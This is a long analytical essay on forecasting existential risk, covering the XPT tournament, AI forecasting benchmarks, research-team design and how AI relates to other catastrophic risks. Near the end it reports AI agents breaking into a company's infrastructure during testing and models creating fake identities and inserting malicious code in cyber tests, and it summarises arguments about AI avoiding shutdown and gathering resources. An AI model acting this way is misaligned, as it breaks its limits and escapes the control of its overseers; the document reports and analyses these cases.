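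Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views. They find this hard to explain if participants weighed the evidence methodically. It makes more sense if participants were looking for support for their existing views, since no event would prove them wrong for decades. Those most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

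The tournament's format didn't help the two groups persuade each other either. Some experts cited Ord's book, and superforecasters replied that this was one philosopher's opinion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. McCluskey saw only part of the tournament, but if this impression was right, few of the "AI experts" knew how the systems worked. Alexander was also hard to persuade, and after considering the results lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI only from 33% to 20–25%.

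The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for the whole group. This is weak evidence for trusting the lower estimates, because that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters outscored the experts on this measure mainly by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom they had been debating for years.

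### The trouble with very small probabilities

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate was a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which was between the estimates of the two groups in the tournament. When the researchers asked again, this time showing people the odds of some rare events, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose whatever was now the lowest number, which suggests that they meant "very unlikely" rather than a particular figure. Examples can improve estimates. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million, then changed this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in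 300,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000.

Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, and most of the experts had already thought about these risks, so the effect on them would presumably be smaller. As of 2024, the institute had not run the same test on either group. Without it, nobody knows how much of the gap between 0.38% and 3% comes from disagreement about AI and how much comes from differences in how people use small numbers.

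Waiting until 2100 won't settle whether the superforecasters or the experts better judged the risk of extinction from AI. The superforecasters gave a 99.6% chance that AI would not cause extinction by then, and the experts gave 97%. If it has not, someone who now considers the two groups equally credible should then be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

### The first results

By 2025, researchers could check 38 of the XPT's 172 forecasts, a total that presumably counts each question once per date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th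 percentiles, and chance could explain the difference. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

As in Tetlock's first study, however, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. They also failed to beat one that assumed no change. These rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the best and worst groups. On questions like these, a planner would gain much more by asking many people than by choosing between generalists and specialists.

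AI was the exception. Both groups underestimated its progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
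| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes of these four questions all followed from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than one question would. Any one of them favours the experts by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. If the four had been independent, together they would have favoured the experts by about 65 to 1.

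The results on climate technology suggest another reason for caution. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only in AI. Their success there may reflect knowledge of where the field was heading, but it may also reflect the optimism of people who work on a technology, which happened to be right in this case.

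The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust, but the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the least accurate. One reason is that people who disagreed sharply about 2100 often gave similar answers about the next few years. The next large set of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

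### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

Participants in the XPT arguably had too many questions to discuss any of them properly, so the institute organised a smaller project on AI alone, with eleven people who thought the risk was low and eleven who thought it was high. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the worried participants.

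For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to each other and met in video calls, some with outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 30. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Karger doesn't think misunderstanding explains this, because by the end most participants could follow the other side's arguments. The two groups also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100.

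The organisers then looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer. Participants said how likely each event was and how it would change their estimates. One event was an independent evaluator concluding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics expected this to raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening. Learning the answer to the best question the organisers found would, on average, close about one point of the 25-point gap. Several such events together might close more of it, and people may be bad at predicting how they will react to news.

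Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction or a comparable disaster, such as the death of half of humanity with a large loss of wellbeing. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group compared advanced AI to the arrival of humans, which quickly drove several other species extinct. Neither view came from specialist knowledge of AI, and more of that knowledge might not have changed either one.

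### Who chooses to study a danger

People who study a risk can be far more worried about it than the profession they come from, because worried people are more likely to choose that work. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 computer scientists think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and the other 900 think the chance is 0.1%, for an average of about 1.1%. If half of the worried scientists and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the new field has 50 worried members and nine unworried ones. Its average estimate is 8.5%, nearly eight times the profession's average, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

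The specialists could still be right, since the 100 may have worried for good reasons and the others may never have looked into the subject. A fairer test would follow people as they enter a field and see whether their estimates rise or fall as they learn more, but the experts in the XPT were already established.

The XPT's organisers recruited experts through professional contacts and open invitations, then chose among about 500 applicants. Karger calls the group a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Since extinction from AI is a common concern in that movement, a sample drawn from ordinary university departments would probably have given a lower median estimate of that risk. However, the most alarmed experts may have been too busy with prevention work to spend four months forecasting, which would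 have lowered the experts' median.

The superforecasters who took part may also have been more worried than superforecasters in general, since three told Karger that they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks. A deeper problem is that people become superforecasters by doing well on questions about the next year or two, when things usually change little. Anyone who habitually expects little change will do well on such questions but badly in a fast-changing field. The forecasts of AI progress fit this explanation, though the superforecasters' advantage on climate technology shows that the same habit often serves them well.

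### Forecasts by AI systems

Generalist forecasters now also compete with AI. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on short-range questions. In October 2025 the best model in the institute's sample trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081. In its report of these scores, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

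In February 2026 the institute published the latest results from its regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the finding that superforecasters were the group most optimistic about automated forecasting, and that their median prediction was that AI would beat their benchmark by 2028. Four years earlier, superforecasters in the XPT had expected slower progress in AI than the experts did. They may have learned from underestimating that progress, or they may know more about forecasting than about mathematics tests.

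By July 2026 the best AI systems had matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, so newer AI systems were being compared with old human forecasts. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

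Part of the benchmark is also easier than it sounds. On some questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came closest. A program that copied the price would therefore have looked like an excellent forecaster.

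A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question in the summer of 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The best people still beat every AI system individually, taking the top four places. In a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that such systems couldn't compete with the best people.

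These systems are extreme generalists, since the same program answers questions about elections, prices and wars. Their success is further evidence that broad knowledge and careful reasoning are enough for ordinary short-range questions. Like everyone else, they lack feedback on forecasts of extinction, and no contest has tested whether their estimates of it can be trusted.

AI systems could be more useful for studying how risks affect one another. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system can answer many questions quickly and cheaply. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts as the first thing researchers still need to test, for example how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Polycrisis researchers could similarly ask how much closing a strait would raise the chance of a grain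 export ban, which is the multiplier they have mostly been unable to supply. They could ask hundreds of such questions about pairs of smaller crises, and score the forecasts whenever the first crisis in a pair occurred. They would still need another way to tell whether closing the strait had caused the ban or whether one war had led to both.

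## Breadth and depth in research teams

Someone has to think of a risk before anyone can forecast it. Researchers then have to model how the disaster would unfold and design a remedy, and a good forecaster may be bad at all three tasks. The best evidence on whether these tasks need breadth or depth comes from studies of inventors and mathematicians and from computer simulations, so it applies only indirectly to catastrophic risk.

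### The burden of knowledge

Researchers have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it, and this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, calls this the burden of knowledge. New researchers can study for longer, or they can learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest. Ted Hoff, for example, had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he was probably the only person in the world who did.

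Jones looked for signs of this burden in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999, and found the ages of about 56,000 inventors through a public website.

| Measure | Change over time | Difference between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors named on each patent | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33 | 1.41 for amusement devices, 2.91 for drugs |
| Age at first patent | Rose by about 0.66 years per decade | About 29 in 31 of 36 fields |
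| How often lone inventors switched fields between patents | Fell by about 6% per decade | Lower where patents built on more earlier work |

To measure how much earlier work lay behind a patent, Jones counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields where this count was higher, teams were larger, but inventors were hardly older when they first patented. Jones explains the similar ages by arguing that few people would enter a field that demanded much more study for the same reward, so people study for about as long in every field and learn a smaller share of the fields with more to learn. The similarity in ages is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jones counted only people who first patented between 25 and 35, which limits how far the averages could differ.

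Each trend could have another cause, such as companies becoming more generous about naming inventors. The combination is harder to explain in other ways, because people who study for longer should become broader unless there is more to learn.

A new theory could reduce how much scientists have to learn by replacing old ones. A reader of the blog post *against the burden of knowledge* points out that this helps only later scientists, because whoever develops the new theory must still master the old ones.

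Suppose it takes five years to reach the frontier of research on one hazard. Doing this for ten hazards would take fifty years. A generalist who spent six months on each would finish in five years, but probably could not improve on the specialists' models of any of them. The links between hazards are more promising for generalists. Few people have studied how an eruption affects grain exports, for instance, so a newcomer has much less to read before finding something new.

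### What happened when Soviet mathematics opened

The Soviet government prevented its mathematicians from publishing abroad and tightly restricted their travel. When the Soviet system collapsed, their results suddenly became available elsewhere. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

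Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had contributed much more to some subfields, such as integral equations, than to others, so the collapse sped up research in some subfields and not in others. The sample contained 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union, with their publications from 1980 to 2000. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields before the collapse, which the authors date to 1989. Generalists were the 10% of mathematicians whose papers were spread most widely across subfields. The authors measured output as the number of papers plus the number of later citations to them.

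After 1989, specialists' output in the less affected subfields fell by about 22% relative to that of generalists. In the most affected subfields, specialists did 83% better than this baseline, which means their output rose by about 43% relative to that of generalists in the same subfields (0.78 × 1.83 = 1.43).

Much of the change came from generalists, whose output in the fast-moving subfields fell by 37% compared with generalists elsewhere. Specialists' output rose by only 16% compared with specialists elsewhere. Specialists in the fast-moving subfields also gained co-authors, which probably increased their lead. Teodoridis and colleagues found the same pattern in Japan, where there is no record of Soviet mathematicians immigrating, so competition for jobs can't be the whole explanation.

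The generalists in this study worked across a fairly narrow range of subjects. A mathematician who divided papers equally between two subfields counted as a generalist, and the most varied person in the sample was only about as spread out as someone who published equally in four or five. Moving between two branches of pure mathematics is much easier than moving between studying volcanoes and studying viruses. Citations also indicate which papers other mathematicians found useful, not whose warnings were right.

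Subject to those limits, the result suggests that breadth is more useful for volcanoes than for AI. Volcanology changes fairly slowly, so a generalist who learns the basics can use them for years and look for connections with other subjects, such as the cables and shipping routes near active volcanoes. A generalist's knowledge of AI may be out of date within months. In the XPT, AI specialists underestimated AI progress less than superforecasters did, which fits this pattern.

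However, Teodoridis and colleagues warn that specialists may lose their advantage when a discovery overturns the foundations of their field. A completely new way of building AI might be such a discovery. Some questions about AI, such as how rival governments behave in an arms race, also change slowly, and AI engineers have no special expertise in them.

### Diversity against ability

People who favour mixed teams often cite a 2004 paper by Hong and Page called *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In its simulation, 2,000 possible solutions lie around a circle, each with a random value from 0 to 100. A problem solver is a rule made of three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11. This solver checks the solutions 1, 4 and 11 places ahead, moves whenever it finds a better one, and stops when none of the three is better. In a team, solvers take turns,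 each starting where the last one stopped, until no member can improve the result.

In a typical run, the ten best solvers scored an average of 87.1 alone and ten randomly chosen ones scored 85.6, but as teams the best scored 93.2 and the random ones 94.7. The best solvers used similar numbers, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. The random solvers were also nearly as able as the best, because even the worst solver scored 84.3. The gap in ability between a virologist and someone who has read one book about viruses is surely much wider than the gap between these solvers.

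Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which has these conditions:

- A solver never makes a solution worse, and gains nothing by trying again from where it stopped.
- No solver always finds the best solution.
- Whenever the team has not reached the best solution, at least one available solver can improve on the current one.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, at some team size, a randomly drawn team beats a team of the same size made up of the best individuals from a larger random draw.

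In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued that the theorem is false as stated, because it fails if two solutions can have the same value, and that the corrected version is trivial. Her example has six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six, and together they always find the best solution. Among 10,000 throws, the best fifty solvers will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best one, and they get stuck wherever one copy would. The theorem therefore compares a team of all the solvers with what is effectively one solver, which is not a choice employers face, since they neither can nor would want to hire fifty copies of the best applicant.

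Thompson also reran the simulation and found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply, calls her mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that randomness matters.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, partly defended Hong and Page. In their replication, the random team won on 97.6% of 1,000 random circles, and they report that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones. But they found a more serious problem with using the result against specialists. Because the values are random, a solver that does well on one circle has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring solutions similar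 values, skill carried over between problems, and teams of experts usually won. Research on catastrophes is probably closer to this version, since someone who understands how one virus spreads has a head start on the next.

Other assumptions can reverse the theorem's conclusion. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) presents a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability. Tests on people have also had mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes research in which diversity beat ability at estimating the number of marbles in a jar, but not at solving a statistical problem.

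For catastrophic risk, the most doubtful assumption is that everyone agrees which of two solutions is better, which Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023) call evaluative consensus in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* Nobody can test two estimates of the chance of extinction the way engineers can test two air filters. Being able to show which answer is better seems to matter in real groups. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, 10–20% of individuals solve a well-known logic puzzle, compared with about 70% of groups, and a member who sees the answer can show the others why it is right. *The more the merrier?* finds that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate.

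Mixed teams should therefore be most useful for finding new risks, because one good suggestion is enough and specialists can check it afterwards. These teams should be less useful for modelling a risk, where a confident outsider can mislead the group without anyone noticing.

### Whether researchers already divide the field by hazard

Supporters of joint assessment often complain that researchers work on one hazard at a time. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found partial support for this complaint. They collected 3,437 documents that use the term "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and grouped those that cite the same sources.

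Ten groups remained after the irrelevant ones were discarded. Four cover specific hazards: AI, climate change, pandemics and new biotechnology. The other six cover topics that apply to more than one hazard, including governance, the field's basic concepts, and resilience and food security. Every group shares at least a few references with the others. Nuclear war has no group of its own, although researchers have studied it for about as long as they have studied climate change.

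No journal serves the whole field. *Futures* is a common choice only for papers on basic concepts, and *AI & Society* only for those on AI and on reasoning about risk. But researchers can change subject quickly. In 2020 the number of new papers on pandemics rose, while the number in every other subject group stayed level or fell.

Shared references don't show that authors work together. A handful of people wrote most of the papers on food security, so the grouping of those papers may partly reflect what they read and cite. The search also missed anyone who studies a hazard without using the field's vocabulary, as many volcanologists and disarmament experts presumably do. The deeper division may be between people who study catastrophic risk as a field and specialists who have never heard of the field. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* describes such a separation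 in medicine and calls it a missed opportunity.

### Three ways to organise the work

A government or foundation that wanted to cover ten hazards could set up one generalist body, support ten separate specialist bodies, or add a small team to connect the specialists.

| Arrangement | Main strength | Cost of coordination | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist body | Uses the same definitions for every risk | Low, because colleagues share an employer and a method | Shallow or outdated technical knowledge, and shared assumptions that distort every estimate |
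| Separate specialist bodies | Deep knowledge and independent methods | Almost none | Missed combinations, double counting and estimates that nobody can compare |
| Specialists with an integrating team | Deep knowledge that others can compare and combine | Moderate | Integrators who misunderstand the specialists or overlook an important link |

A generalist body is good at comparing risks and noticing neglected ones. Its staff may resemble what *Making better decisions in groups* calls "explorers", who consider many possibilities but may act too late. Specialists may resemble "exploiters", who keep refining their first explanation.

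Advocates of integration tend to overlook that when separate groups use different methods, a mistake in one need not spread to the rest. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues for maintaining different approaches for a time before a group settles on one. Specialists should therefore write down their own estimates before an integrating team shows them anyone else's.

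Researchers sometimes have to build on one another's results, as when crop modellers use a climate model's projections of nuclear winter. Errors can then pass down the chain. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, found that whether such a chain beats independent work depends on the complexity of the problem and the skill of the people solving it.

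An integrating team can save a lot of time. If ten specialists each spent two hours a week with every other specialist, each would spend 18 hours a week in meetings. If they met only the integrators, each would spend two hours, and the integrators would spend 20 hours in total. But if the integrators overlook a link, everyone else may miss it too. Misunderstandings are also likely, and Hankins and colleagues found that ways of working that limit the damage from them in one setting can increase it in another. A sensible precaution is for integrators to send their summaries back to the specialists for correction.

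The integrators can consult specialists instead of mastering ten subjects themselves. To estimate the danger of an eruption followed by export bans, they could ask volcanologists how much of the harvest would fail, and trade economists how likely governments would then be to stop exports. They could also check whether a remedy for one risk worsens another, which the remedy's designers have little reason to do.

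An integrating team is probably the best permanent arrangement for modelling risks and choosing remedies, though the evidence for it is indirect. Finding new risks may not need a permanent body. The biologists who warned about mirror life, for example, came from several specialities and worked together on that single danger. For fast-moving subjects such as AI, the integrating team should include people who have recently done technical research, and replace them every few years before their knowledge goes out of date.

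## AI as one risk among many, as a multiplier, or as the dominant risk

A team that connects specialists in ten hazards has to decide how much attention to give AI. If AI is one hazard among ten, it should get attention in proportion to its estimated size. If AI makes the other nine worse, every specialist needs to know something about it. If AI outweighs them all, the team might do better to work on little else. These views can overlap, since the largest hazard may also worsen the others.

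### AI as one entry on a list

People who care about a cause can nearly always find a reason why it is special. The best argument for putting AI on the same scale as other risks is that it makes them state a probability and an outcome, which others can dispute. AI can still rank as the largest risk, as it does on Ord's list.

Comparing AI with other risks on a common scale also protects against hype. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three camps in the debate about AI's future. The "mirage" camp thinks people oversell today's systems, and worries about fraud, wasted investment and careless use. The "normal technology" camp compares AI to electricity, which changed a great deal, but gradually. The "autonomous power" camp thinks today's systems may lead to AI that escapes human control. Only the third camp has a strong reason to treat AI as different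 in kind from other risks.

It is hard to say what the "AI" entry should contain. The Global Challenges Foundation lists AI in military decisions, the Lancet Commission lists malicious use, and the *One Earth* panel spread AI over several entries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into misuse by people, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) and systemic effects such as mass unemployment. Grey and Segerie add that many of the more than 1,600 documented AI risks don't fit any single category.

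Misuse is the hardest part of AI risk to list separately, because it overlaps with other entries. Suppose terrorists would need AI's help for 30% of the risk that Ord assigns to engineered pandemics. An analyst who moved that one percentage point to the AI entry would raise AI from 10% to 11% and lower pandemics from 3.3% to 2.3%. A funder might then move money from biology to AI, although the best defences, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA, would be the same.

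### AI as a multiplier of other risks

The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, spent 18 months studying how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. More than 300 people attended its workshops. Its *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (August 2026) concludes that AI is more than a new category of risk and "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist".

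The federation uses a formula common in national security, which resembles the one from Liu and colleagues:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

AI can affect all three terms. It may help attackers, add weak points to the systems that people rely on, and leave less time to contain the damage. Because the terms multiply, the risk would double if AI raised each one by 26%. But AI could also lower them, for example by helping defenders find software flaws before attackers do.

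The Federation of American Scientists thinks today's AI threatens nuclear stability less by acting on its own than by changing what leaders believe and how fast they feel they must respond. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false satellite warning of an attack. An officer with less time, or more trust in the machine, might have believed it.

Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once a decade and officers recognise 99% of them as false. War would then start this way about once in 1,000 years. If haste lowered the figure to 95%, war would start about once in 200 years. If AI helped officers raise it to 99.9%, war would start about once in 10,000 years. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small change in reliability, in either direction, could greatly change the risk of war.

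Most public debate is about AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons, which Rockström and colleagues call the most serious long-term danger of military AI. According to another chapter of the same report, this focus is too narrow, and the greater concern is the growing overlap between conventional and nuclear forces, which could let a conventional war escalate. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) also treats that overlap as a separate source of risk, along with AI's effects on the nuclear balance. For example, AI might help one side find the other's hidden missiles.

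In biology, the worry is that AI will enable more people to do harm. Grey and Segerie write that a single motivated person with AI might achieve what once took a team of experts. If 1,000 people could make a pandemic virus, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of releasing one in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000. If AI raised their number to 10,000, the risk would be about 1 in 100. The technology is advancing quickly. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers used AI to create a synthetic virus. However, designing a virus is only one step in causing a pandemic, and the same tools could speed up vaccine development.

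If Ord's estimates are roughly right, the biological route to extinction matters far more than the nuclear one. Multiplying the existential risk from nuclear war by five would add 0.4 percentage points, while doubling the risk from engineered pandemics would add 3.3.

AI could also make it harder for people to agree on what is happening during a crisis. In *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) distinguishes such informational effects from material ones, such as energy and mineral use. One informational effect is that AI can synchronise systems. If many banks or ministries rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake on the same day, as with Manheim's identical components.

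Material effects can be the opposite of what an engineer expects. Pérez-Ortiz cites research in which self-driving cars produced 21% lower emissions on the road, but self-driving electric cars might produce about 8% more than ordinary electric ones once researchers counted manufacturing and extra travel. This effect is too small to decide humanity's future, but it shows why studying the car alone can mislead.

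The last route is through the state's ability to govern. Many agencies lack staff who can judge a company's claims about its own AI. The federation also warns that people who depend on automated systems may lose the skill to notice when those systems are wrong. A health ministry with these weaknesses would respond worse to any pandemic, whether or not AI had helped cause it.

### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

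Some researchers think AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if it acts only through other problems. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive route to catastrophe with an accumulative one.

On the decisive route, one superintelligent system causes the catastrophe. The usual argument starts from the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. It adds that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In Nick Bostrom's example, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible removes the people who might interfere. Each resource it gains makes the next one easier to get, and nothing else is strong enough to stop it.

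The accumulative route needs no superintelligence. Kasirzadeh's argument runs as follows:

1. Many separate AI systems cause limited harm in the economy, politics and the military.
2. Each harm spreads to the systems that are connected to it.
3. The harms meet and strengthen one another, as when unemployment makes propaganda more effective.
4. Society becomes worse at correcting its mistakes, so new shocks do more damage.
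5. An event that society would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and nobody can tell real recordings from fakes. AI-driven cyberattacks then knock out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people distrust official instructions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

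The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Suppose a society begins with 30 points of resilience, loses five a year to AI-related harm and repairs four. After 20 years it has ten points left, so a cyberattack that removes 12 would make it collapse, whereas the same attack at the start would have left it with 18. If the society repaired five points a year instead, it would still have 30 after 20 years. The danger therefore depends on whether repair keeps pace with harm, and the story set in 2040 simply assumes that it doesn't.

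Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, so a collapse would spread everywhere. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent, and only a permanent one would be existential. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh accepts that the complexity is real and says researchers should look for early warning signs and build simulations. That is a reasonable research plan, but in proposing it Kasirzadeh concedes that the hypothesis doesn't yet have much evidence.

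For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh recommends that regulators in each sector watch for harm and share what they find. Someone who works to curb online fraud or surveillance might then be reducing existential risk too, but Ord warns that almost any good cause has some connection to it.

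### The argument that AI outweighs everything else

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) sets out three claims that many people in AI safety now share. The first is that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at nearly every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world within years, rather than the decades that electricity took.

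If all three are true, AI could outweigh the other threats. It would arrive before most of them are likely to strike, and it could cause extinction on its own. After a nuclear war, some people would probably still have food and nobody would be looking for them, but a hostile superintelligence could search for survivors. AI could also change every other risk on the list. It might design vaccines in days if people controlled it, but it might kill everyone if they didn't.

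The last reason is more complicated than its supporters usually suggest. Take Ord's 10% for AI and about 6.7% for everything else, and treat the two as independent. The result depends on what a controllable AI would do to the other risks:

| Effect of controllable AI on other risks | Gain in survival from removing the 10% AI risk (percentage points) | Gain from removing all other risks (percentage points) |
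|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 9.7 | 3.0 |
| None | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Doubles them | 8.7 | 12.0 |

The hope that AI will solve other problems therefore mostly lowers the value of working on pandemics and nuclear war, and hardly raises the value of making AI safe. If AI doubled the other risks instead, removing them would be worth more than removing the danger of AI itself. Someone who accepts both the multiplier view and Ord's numbers has a good reason to spend more on reducing biological risks.

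Evidence that AI might escape control has grown. In 2026, during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. These incidents show that models sometimes break rules to finish a task and that current safeguards don't reliably stop them, though not that a model wants power or could kill everyone.

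Staff at the leading companies are worried too. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026) that the gap between AI's power and people's ability to control it is growing dangerously fast (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios, November). Two months earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers can only nudge AI towards better behaviour.

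These people have seen systems that outsiders haven't, which is a strong reason to listen to them. But two dozen sources are a small sample, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to contact a journalist. They can report that a model ignored its instructions more reliably than they can estimate the chance of extinction, which also depends on governments, armies and luck.

### When advanced AI might arrive

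In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

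The forecasters' main evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Simple projections of recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the forecasters' full model, adjusted to match METR's figure, gives February 2027. Much of this evidence concerns one company, so the projections could all be wrong for the same reason.

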